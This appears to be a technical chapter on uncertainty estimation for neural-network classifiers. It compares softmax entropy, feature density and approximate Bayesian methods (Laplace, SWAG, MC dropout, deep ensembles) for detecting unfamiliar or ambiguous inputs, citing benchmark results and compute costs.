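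Their general result is that if an ensemble's averaged predictions have similar entropy on two inputs, but its members disagree more about one of them, then at least one member must have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. This follows because the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members plus a term for their disagreement. When the total is the same and the disagreement is larger, the members' own entropies must be smaller on average. Nobody knows in advance whether a given network is one of the misleading members, so its entropy cannot be relied on to rank the two inputs correctly.

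This proof mainly compares unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones, because it requires the two averaged predictions to have similar entropy. On a clear digit, all the members are confident and agree, so the entropy of the average is close to zero and the condition usually fails. Pearce and colleagues accept that single networks vary more on unfamiliar inputs, but they also expect the average softmax entropy to be higher on them than on ordinary training images.

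Softmax entropy can be a poor guide in active learning, where a program repeatedly chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next, ideally those from which the network will learn most. When Mukhoti and colleagues used it to choose clean MNIST digits, the network needed 245 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy. With a score based on the density of the training data (described below), it needed 160. They then offered 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Softmax entropy favours ambiguous digits, from which the network learns little, so selecting by it peaked at about 50% accuracy, while selecting by density reached 70% with 240 images.

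Mixing the two kinds of doubt may matter less for a monitor meant to catch errors, because classifiers often get ambiguous inputs wrong and an alarm is then justified. It does harm when the two kinds call for different actions. An ambiguous X-ray may need a blood test or a second reader, whereas a batch of X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner may be a reason to stop using the classifier. The mixing also does harm when ambiguous cases use up reviewers' limited time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds a more basic objection, that doubt about which known class is correct differs from doubt about whether the input belongs to any of them. A monitor that confuses them raises a false alarm on a familiar but ambiguous input and misses an unfamiliar input that strongly resembles one class.

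### Measuring familiarity by feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues propose using separate scores for the two kinds of doubt. Before its last layer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. After ordinary training, they run the training images through the network once and fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. For a new image with features h, the density is the average over the K classes, weighted by how common each class is:

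$$q(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} q(h \mid c)\, q(c)$$

A low density means few training images had similar features, so the monitor should treat the input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, softmax entropy can indicate whether the image is ambiguous. The method doesn't need examples of unfamiliar data, and it runs the network only once per prediction.

The results below are AUROCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with the CIFAR results averaged over 25 runs. The ensemble has five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet, and its score is the entropy of their averaged prediction.

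| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax entropy | Ensemble | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |

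Density beats softmax entropy in every row and usually matches or beats the ensemble, which takes several times as much compute to train and run. All three methods do poorly in the last row, ImageNet-O. This dataset contains photographs of unseen classes, selected because a classifier gave them high confidence, so it is deliberately unfair to softmax. It still shows that softmax entropy can perform at about chance on natural photographs, and density does only modestly better.

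### Feature overlap

Feature density can detect an unfamiliar image only if the network gives it unfamiliar features. If a shoe and a digit produce the same features, they get the same softmax entropy, the same density, and the same value for any other score computed from those features. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it favors features that separate the training classes, so a network can discard whatever else would distinguish a shoe from a digit.

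Pearce and colleagues showed handwritten digits to a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots. The network consistently gave the digits the features of ankle boots and classified them as boots with high confidence. The digits overlapped with the training data in feature space, so the high confidence did not come from extrapolating far beyond that data.

To reduce such overlap, Mukhoti and colleagues combine residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Together these tend to keep different inputs apart. In the ImageNet-O test, density had an AUROC of 63.2% with a wide residual network but only 51.7% with VGG-16, an older design without residual connections.

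Some unfamiliar images have distinctive features but ordinary logits. *CORE* (2026) notes that a classifier's last layer reads only part of the feature vector. With 512 features and 10 classes, for example, the logits depend on at most 10 directions, so an image's features can change along the other 502 without affecting any softmax score. A density score can still detect such a change. However, in the *CORE* benchmarks, results for feature-based methods such as this varied more between convolutional networks and transformers than those for any other category, while logit-based methods were the most consistent.

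Hein and colleagues ran a training experiment that helps to separate overlap from extrapolation. They added smoothed noise images to the CIFAR-10 training data and trained the network to give all ten classes equal probability on them. Test error stayed at 8.87%, and mean confidence on new noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value. Mean confidence fell from 80.0% to 32.7% on house numbers, but only from 76.4% to 76.1% on CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 photographs share features with the CIFAR-10 classes, and training a network to give low confidence on noise does not remove those features.

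### Saturation

As one logit grows much larger than the others, its probability gets so close to 1 that even large differences between inputs barely affect it, even without the rounding described in the previous section. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives an example with two CIFAR-100 images. The network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the second, ranking the true class 27th, but its confidence was still 0.998. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, a score that keeps the logits' overall level, was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

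A monitor with a tuned threshold only needs scores in the right order, and 0.998 is below 1.0, so the example is weaker evidence against softmax confidence than it looks. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, using the log-sum score to restore the overall level of the logits made little difference on CIFAR-10. The log-sum score had an AUROC of 94.6% on house numbers, against 94.4% for softmax entropy, and did slightly worse than entropy on CIFAR-100 images (88.9% against 89.4%).

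### Why softmax often notices unfamiliar inputs anyway

Softmax confidence performs surprisingly well given how many ways it can fail. Pearce and colleagues attribute its success to two tendencies of trained networks.

The last layer of a softmax network has a weight vector for each class, and the logit of a class is high when the features point in the direction of its vector. Training pushes the features of each class into a tight cluster around its vector and spreads the vectors apart as evenly as possible. This leaves a lot of space between the clusters, near the class boundaries, and the network gives low confidence to any input that lands there.

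To test whether the arrangement of the weight vectors matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed them in various patterns and trained the rest of the network on three classes of MNIST digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, so accuracy did not indicate which versions were good at recognising clothing as unfamiliar. Only those with evenly spread or ordinary trainable weight vectors were.

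The other tendency is filtering. The later layers of a deep network respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated image rarely contains those patterns at full strength or in the usual combination. Its features h therefore tend to be smaller in magnitude and to point in an unusual direction. Both effects lower the confidence, as one can see by writing each logit in terms of lengths and angles:

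$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Here w_k is the weight vector of class k and θ_k is its angle to the features. Smaller features shrink all the logits, exactly as a higher temperature does. If the weight vectors are evenly spread, a larger angle to the nearest one also lowers the confidence. With some further simplification, Pearce and colleagues arrive at a single formula:

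$$\mathrm{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \max_k \cos\theta_k\right)\right]}$$

For ten classes, features of length 10 that point straight along a weight vector give an MSP of 0.9999. Halving both the length and the cosine reduces it to 0.70. The formula is a rough model of a real network, but it shows why an input with few recognisable patterns can get low confidence even if nobody trained the network to produce low confidence on such inputs.

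Pearce and colleagues tested filtering on a very small input space. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible patterns, and trained a network on them. They then drew more than 100 million patterns at random and looked at the ones that received the highest confidence for each class. These patterns were noisy, but they all contained features reminiscent of the digits, which would not be expected if confidence were unrelated to the training data. This is good evidence against the idea that a network is confident about arbitrary inputs, but weaker evidence about images from cameras and scanners, because unfamiliar real-world images are full of edges, textures and shapes that random patterns almost never contain.

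Pearce and colleagues also argue that the usual two-dimensional diagrams of overconfidence are misleading. Two-dimensional data has no patterns for a network to filter, and the obvious way to create an outlier is to move outwards, which is where ReLU networks fail. An unfamiliar photograph is rarely just a brighter version of a familiar one. Their argument is reasonable for images but weak for a table of laboratory values, where a feature can move outwards and the network may have little to filter.

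### How much each cause costs

In the same paper, Pearce and colleagues used the ResNet-18 tests from the previous section to estimate how much each kind of failure lowers AUROC. They divided the logits by 10 before computing entropy and attributed any gain to reduced saturation. They attributed any further gain from switching to feature density to avoiding extrapolation and ambiguity together, because density does not depend on where the class boundaries lie. They attributed the remaining gap between density's AUROC and 100% to feature overlap.

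| Training set | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Saturation caused none of the loss in these tests. On average, feature overlap caused more of it than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, though it caused less than they did on the two simplest datasets. If these results are right, the failure discussed most in the theoretical literature is a minor one for ordinary image classifiers, and a better score computed from the same features can recover only about a third of the loss.

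The split depends on how well the Gaussians describe the features. If a better density estimate could separate more images, some of the 7.4 points would move to the other column. Pearce and colleagues worked hard to tune their estimate and found it better than the alternative they tried, but they cannot rule out that a better one exists.

Pre-training on ImageNet almost eliminated the loss, with entropy losing only 0.3 points to saturation and 0.2 to extrapolation and ambiguity. Feature density was essentially perfect. A network that has learned to recognise a wide range of objects has more varied features, which presumably leaves less room for overlap.

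However, the tasks changed along with the networks. The new tasks used satellite photographs, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves, and it may be easier to tell a cat from a satellite photograph than a CIFAR-10 image from a CIFAR-100 one. Earlier work by Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika, whose results Pearce and colleagues list, gives a cleaner comparison because the task was CIFAR-10 both with and without pre-training. Pre-training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.8% to 95.7% on house numbers and from 77.6% to 83.8% on a mixture of other datasets. These gains are worthwhile, but much of the loss remains.

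Pearce and colleagues limit their claims in other ways too. Their training data contain little ambiguity, and their unfamiliar images come from unrelated datasets chosen arbitrarily, so softmax may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data. Their results also don't cover calibration, networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, or deliberately altered inputs, which can also produce high confidence.

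### Can softmax express epistemic uncertainty?

Papers on Bayesian methods often assert that deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, "cannot capture epistemic uncertainty", as Gal, Islam and Ghahramani wrote in 2017. Pearce and colleagues collected a page of such statements, including one from Pearce's own doctoral thesis.

Softmax confidence does carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. On benchmarks of unfamiliar images, it typically reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99%, while a score with no such information would get 50%. Methods designed specifically to capture epistemic uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues suggest treating the ability to capture this uncertainty as a matter of degree, and they speculate that ensembles and Bayesian methods may partly work by strengthening tendencies that ordinary networks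 already have.

A single softmax output does not separate doubt about the right model from ambiguity in the data, and for inputs far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's confidence provably rises when it should fall. Any sensitivity softmax has to unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of training and varies with the network and the inputs. The same kind of score has an AUROC of 94.4% for detecting house numbers, 89.4% for CIFAR-100 photographs, and about 50% for images selected to fool a classifier. A team relying on softmax scores should therefore test them on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes, since almost any monitor does well on unrelated images.

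## Approximating a Bayesian neural network

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. Networks with these other weights mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian averaging combines their predictions, so their disagreement can affect the output. Practical methods approximate this average in different ways, so they add different amounts of computation to training and to each prediction.

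### Bayes' rule for weights

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and 𝒟 for its training data. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over weights chosen before training, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(𝒟 | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the correct training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

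$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

For a new input x, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

The calculation would be easy if only two sets of weights were possible. Suppose they are equally probable before training and have likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01. Then Z is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.02, and the posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%. If the first network gives a new scan a 90% probability of showing a tumour and the second gives it 30%, the averaged prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%.

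A real network may have ten million weights. Trying every combination of just ten values per weight would take 10^10,000,000 evaluations. The integral for Z also has no exact formula, because the likelihood is a complicated, nonlinear function of the weights. Even with Z known, the averaged prediction is a second integral over the same space, and it must be computed again for each input.

Most methods therefore draw S sets of weights θ₁ to θ_S from the posterior, or from something that resembles it, and take a plain average:

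$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Each term requires a forward pass, which is one run of a network on the input.

Ordinary training already does part of the Bayesian calculation. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) explains that the usual classification loss is the negative log-likelihood, and that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Minimising the two together finds the weights at a peak of the posterior. An ordinary network uses only this one point, so its predictions don't account for the width of the peak or for any other peaks.

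David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992, and Radford Neal developed Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for them in work published as a book in 1996. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) says that Bayesian methods were state of the art for neural networks in the late 1990s. Networks then grew to millions of weights, and the original methods required too much computation.

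### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling from the true posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the training loss.

1. Start from some set of weights and give the ball a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its motion in small steps, using the slope of the loss.
3. Accept the weights where it ends up or return to the old ones, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation.
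4. Repeat many times, storing the weights at intervals.

In the long run, the ball visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The acceptance rule only compares two sets of weights, so Z cancels out and we don't need to compute it.

Step 2 is computationally demanding because every small simulated step needs the slope of the loss over the entire training set, whereas ordinary training estimates the slope from a small batch. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, one simulated step takes about as much computation as 390 ordinary updates. Stochastic-gradient versions also use batches, and in theory they sample from the posterior if the steps are infinitely small. At practical step sizes they introduce errors, and Maddox and colleagues describe them as quite difficult to tune. Every version stores S complete networks and runs all of them for each prediction.

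### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a simple family of distributions q(θ), most often an independent Gaussian for every weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The training objective, which researchers call the evidence lower bound, is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

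The first term is high when weights drawn from q fit the data. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior. The objective equals ln Z minus the divergence between q and the posterior. Since ln Z is constant, raising the objective brings q closer to the posterior, even though Z and the posterior are unknown.

Each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. At every training step, the program draws a random number ε for each weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, runs a batch through the network, and adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent. The trained model stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network. To make a prediction, it draws S sets of weights and runs a forward pass with each.

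Independent Gaussians can't represent correlations between weights. If the data fix only the sum of two weights, the posterior is a long, narrow ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. The best independent Gaussians fit inside the ridge, so they are much too narrow along its length and understate the model's uncertainty. Variational methods are also hard to train on large architectures such as deep residual networks, according to Maddox and colleagues.

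### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation begins with a network that someone has already trained. Daxberger and colleagues expand the loss ℒ around the trained weights θ* in a Taylor series. The first-order term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves a quadratic bowl:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^{\top} H\, (\theta - \theta^*)$$

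The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The posterior is proportional to e^(−ℒ), so if the loss is quadratic, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the Gaussian is narrow. For a single weight, if the prior contributes a curvature of 1 and the data contribute 99, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the data contribute nothing, the standard deviation stays at its prior value of 1.

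For a network with ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so the full calculation is infeasible. Daxberger and colleagues review several ways to shrink it. The crudest keeps only the diagonal, which again treats the weights as independent. KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, represents each layer's block of H as a product of two much smaller matrices. A more drastic option applies the approximation only to the last layer and fixes the other weights at their trained values. With 512 features and 10 classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, excluding biases. Its full Hessian has about 26 million entries, which a computer can handle, and the two KFAC factors together have about 262,000.

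Daxberger and colleagues also recommend the last-layer version for networks that are already trained. It usually worked better than the version for all layers, which tended to underfit. The diagonal approximation did significantly worse than KFAC. Their software fits the last layer with KFAC by default and then tunes the prior variance. This needs no validation data, because the Laplace approximation also gives an estimate of Z, and a good prior variance makes Z large.

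With a Gaussian over the last layer, the logits have a Gaussian distribution too. If the last layer receives features h, then logit k has its usual value z_k as its mean and a variance of v_k = hᵀΣ_k h, where Σ_k is the covariance of the weights for that class. One option is to sample logits from this distribution and average the softmax outputs. A formula called the probit approximation avoids sampling. For two classes, with z as the difference between the logits and v as its variance, the averaged probability is approximately

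$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}}$$

The square root acts as a per-input temperature that increases with the variance. Either way, the prediction takes only one pass through the most compute-intensive part of the network.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports wall-clock times for predicting the CIFAR-10 test set. An ordinary network took 1.2 seconds. The last-layer version took 1.7 seconds, even though it sampled the last layer 100 times instead of using the formula. The all-layer versions, using 20 samples, took 100 seconds with a diagonal covariance and 151 seconds with Kronecker factors. Fitting the last-layer version took 23 seconds.

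The formula for v_k also shows which failures a last-layer method can catch. Feature overlap is as harmful as it was for softmax, because inputs with the same features get the same variances. But if the features change in a direction that the class weights are insensitive to and the training data never varied in, the variances grow, because the data have not narrowed the prior there.

### Distance from the data

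Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer limits the confidence of a two-class ReLU network far from its training data. The two-class ray from the previous section makes the effect visible. There, the logit gap was 0.5a at distance a, and the single network's confidence reached 0.993 at a = 10. Now let the 0.5 be the mean of a last-layer weight with variance 1. The logit gap has a mean of 0.5a and a variance of a², and the probit approximation gives the averaged confidence:

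$$p(a) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(a)}}, \qquad z(a) = \frac{0.5a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi a^2/8}}$$

For large a, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to a, so z(a) levels off at about 0.80 and the confidence at about 0.69.

| Distance a | Single network | Gaussian over the last layer | With added cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
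| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The averaged confidence levels off at about 69%, above the one half that would express complete ignorance. Far along the ray, nearly every sampled network assigns a probability close to 1 to one class, and the sign of its weight determines which. About 69% of a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1 lies above zero, so about 69% of the networks favor the same class however far the input moves.

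Softmax entropy still falls along this ray, from 0.67 nats at a = 1 to 0.62 at a = 20, so a monitor would wrongly rate the distant input as slightly less uncertain than the nearby one. In most trained networks, confidence near the data is much higher than 0.60, so a confidence of 0.69 would stand out as low. The level at which confidence settles depends on how wide the posterior is. If the weight has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, confidence levels off at 0.9997, which is useless for monitoring. Increasing the prior variance lowers this level, but it also makes the network less confident on ordinary inputs.

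Kristiadi and colleagues tested the result on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using random noise images with pixel values scaled up by a factor of 100 as the distant inputs. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the single network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on the noise. Its AUROC for separating noise from photographs was 11.3%, far below chance, because it was usually more confident on the noise. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, the mean confidence on noise was 50.6% and the AUROC was 99.5%. However, the test was easier than it looks because they had chosen the prior variance using uniform noise images as examples of unfamiliar data, and the test images were scaled-up versions of the same kind of noise.

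The proof covers only two classes, and the results for ten classes were mixed. The last-layer version perfectly separated noise scaled by 2,000 from CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, however, it remained 99.9% confident about the noise, and its AUROC was 9.6%, compared with 97.3% for the version with Kronecker factors for all layers. A team that relies on the last-layer version for inputs with no natural upper limit, such as laboratory values, should therefore test it on extreme inputs.

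*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up, shows how to bring the confidence down to 1/K for K classes. The logit variance of a finite ReLU network grows only with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows no faster than the mean. The extension adds an independent source of variance, derived from an infinite set of ReLU units, that grows with the cube of the distance and is negligible near the training data. The last column of the table illustrates this by adding 0.1a³ to the variance, which makes the confidence peak and then fall towards one half. The extension works on a trained network and leaves the mean of the logits unchanged.

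### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but it takes the shape from the path of the training algorithm instead of from second derivatives. Maddox and colleagues start with a trained network and continue training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of converging. Once per pass over the data, the program updates a running average of each weight and of its square. These give the mean of the Gaussian and a variance for each weight. The program also keeps the last K deviations from the running average, which record how the weights move together. It stores K + 2 vectors the size of the network, or 22 if K is 20.

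To make a prediction, the program draws S sets of weights from this Gaussian and averages the outputs. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages measured on training data. Those averages are wrong for a newly drawn network, so the program must recompute them by running training data through each network before using it. A monitor that draws its networks in advance does this only once, but must store all S networks.

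The justification for SWAG is more empirical than theoretical. Maddox and colleagues found that the posterior was roughly Gaussian along the directions in which the weights had moved, and that the SWAG distribution closely matched its shape. They also found that deep networks violate the assumptions of an earlier theory, which held that the path of stochastic gradient descent samples from the posterior.

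### MC dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes leaving it on. In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, the network processes the same input T times, with different units switched off each time, and the monitor averages the T outputs. This requires no change to training and only one stored network.

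Their justification is that dropout training is already a form of variational inference. Each random choice of units amounts to drawing weight matrices from the distribution

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where M_i holds the trained weights of layer i and p_i is the probability of keeping a unit. Gal and Ghahramani show that minimising the usual loss with dropout and weight decay also minimises, up to approximations, the divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model with a distribution over functions. The T passes are then T samples from the approximate posterior.

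The method requires a network with dropout layers. Bernhardt and colleagues had to add one, with a dropout probability of 0.1, after each layer of weights in the medical classifiers they benchmarked. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow with T. This works in a data centre with spare processors, but a small computer in a car may have to run them one after another.

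### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks separately, each from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different order, and average their output probabilities. They recommend M = 5. The method uses the ordinary classification loss, with optional training on slightly perturbed inputs. Storage and the number of forward passes grow in proportion to M.

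Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this made results worse. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks benefit from seeing all of them. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety among the members.

### Costs and requirements

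The compute figures below are relative to training and running one network. They come from Daxberger and colleagues, with two exceptions. The figure for the all-layer Laplace approximation comes from the CIFAR-10 timings by Kristiadi and colleagues, and the figure for MC dropout follows from the number of passes.

| Method | Change to training | What is stored | Forward passes per prediction | Cost |
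|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Sampling replaces ordinary training | S networks | S | 2 to 5 times for training and prediction (stochastic-gradient version) |
| Variational inference | New loss, with a mean and a variance for each weight | Twice the numbers of one network | S | 2 to 5 times for training and prediction |
| Laplace, last layer | None, but a short fit afterwards | One network and a small covariance | 1 | Negligible |
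| Laplace, all layers | None, but a longer fit afterwards | One network and factors for every layer | S when sampling | About 80 to 130 times for prediction, with 20 samples |
| SWAG | Extra training at a constant learning rate | K + 2 copies of the weights | S, plus a batch-normalisation update for each sampled network | Almost 2 times for training, over 10 times for prediction with 30 samples |
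| MC dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | One network | T | About T times the computation for prediction |
| Deep ensemble | Train M networks | M networks | M | 2 to 5 times for training and prediction |

The multiples for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are modest only because Daxberger and colleagues timed a version that uses small batches and few samples. A full run, which computes the gradient of the loss on all the data, would take far longer.

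For a team that already has a network in service, the second column may matter more than the last. Validating that network may have taken months, and most of these methods would replace it or change its answers. Only the Laplace approximation and, if the network has dropout layers, MC dropout can use the existing weights. With two classes, the Laplace approximation and the probit formula also leave every decision unchanged, because they divide the logit gap by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. MC dropout can change decisions, so a team that adopts it should measure the accuracy of the averaged predictions again, or use them only for the uncertainty score and keep the original network's answers.

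### Whether MC dropout and ensembles are Bayesian

Researchers disagree about whether MC dropout and deep ensembles count as Bayesian. The answer affects which theoretical arguments a monitor's designer can use.

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is the main argument for MC dropout. If dropout training minimises the distance to a posterior, MC dropout is as Bayesian as any other variational method. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that people usually fix the dropout rate without using the training data, but any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on that data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

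For example, if a weight has a trained value of 2 and dropout keeps its unit with probability 0.9, the weight's standard deviation is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.6. Now suppose the network trains on a million examples instead of a thousand, and the weight's trained value is still 2. The standard deviation is still 0.6, even though the true posterior for a weight that the data determine would be about thirty times narrower. A variant called concrete dropout learns the dropout rate during training. This answers the objection to fixed rates, but it gives up the main advantage of MC dropout, which is that it works on networks trained in the usual way.

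Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and puts increasing weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can be an advantage when none of them is true. Daxberger and colleagues nevertheless include ensembles among their Bayesian baselines. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that both ensembles and MC dropout "discard the formal theoretical foundations" of variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

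The best argument for calling ensembles Bayesian is that the posterior has many separate peaks, and networks trained from different starting points usually end up at different ones. A Laplace or SWAG Gaussian covers only one peak. Five networks at five peaks may therefore approximate the Bayesian average better than a careful description of the area around one peak, even though the inventors of ensembling did not derive it from Bayes' rule.

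However, training a deep ensemble does not ensure that its members represent the posterior in the right proportions. Each member is weighted equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds its peak. The problem is clearest in logistic regression, a classifier whose loss has a single minimum when trained with weight decay. Five training runs on the same ten examples would all reach the same weights and make identical predictions, even though the posterior would still be wide. The disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from the many minima of deep networks, and it need not change with the amount of evidence as the width of a posterior would.

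The objections to ensembles correctly describe what the method computes, but a Bayesian derivation guarantees less than it seems to. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that priors chosen for convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainties, and that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the inputs change. The limit on confidence far from the training data does not depend on Bayes' rule either. Kristiadi and colleagues state that their Gaussian over the weights need not be a posterior, so any Gaussian with enough variance would do. A monitor should therefore be chosen by testing it on the failures that matter rather than by whether it is Bayesian.

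### Making inference cheaper

Much of the recent work tries to remove the repeated forward passes. These passes are a particular burden for monitors, because estimates from a few samples are least reliable on the inputs where an alarm matters most. Klein and colleagues varied the number of samples from a variational network. The average softmax entropy was stable with few samples, but the measure of disagreement between samples needed many more, especially when a digit classifier was given images of clothing, which it had not been trained on.

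Their remedy is the probabilistic forward pass, which computes the result of infinitely many samples approximately in a single run. Variational inference already treats each weight as a Gaussian. The new method treats each unit's output as a Gaussian too, and passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer. For a weight with mean μ_w and variance σ_w², multiplied by an independent input with mean μ_h and variance σ_h², the product has

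$$\text{mean} = \mu_w \mu_h, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_w^2\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_h^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_h^2$$

If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and its input has mean 3 and variance 0.16, their product has mean 6 and variance 2.93. A layer adds up many such products. The output of a ReLU unit is not exactly Gaussian, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

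Standard software has no operations for this, so Klein and colleagues wrote their own and compiled them for the ARM processors found in phones and embedded devices. They trained the network with ordinary variational inference, calibrated its uncertainty, and then fine-tuned it with the new forward pass. With small batches, prediction was up to 3,900 times faster than with the variational network. The networks were about as good as before at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 classifier and at separating ambiguous digits from clothing.

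The 3,900-fold speed-up is relative to a sampling-based Bayesian network, not an ordinary one, and part of it comes from careful tuning of the code for the processor. The single pass still takes more computation than a softmax network's, and it loses some detail. If half the sampled networks assign nearly all their probability to one class and half to another, their logits form two clusters, which a single Gaussian merges into one.

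Another approach is to let the networks in an ensemble share most of their layers. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), evaluates ensembles in which one shared network computes the features and only the last layer has several copies. An extra term in the training loss pushes the copies towards different predictions, since they might otherwise agree on every input. The method can start from a pretrained network, and it had the fastest inference of all the uncertainty methods in the thesis. However, like the last-layer Laplace approximation, it can only use information that the shared features retain.

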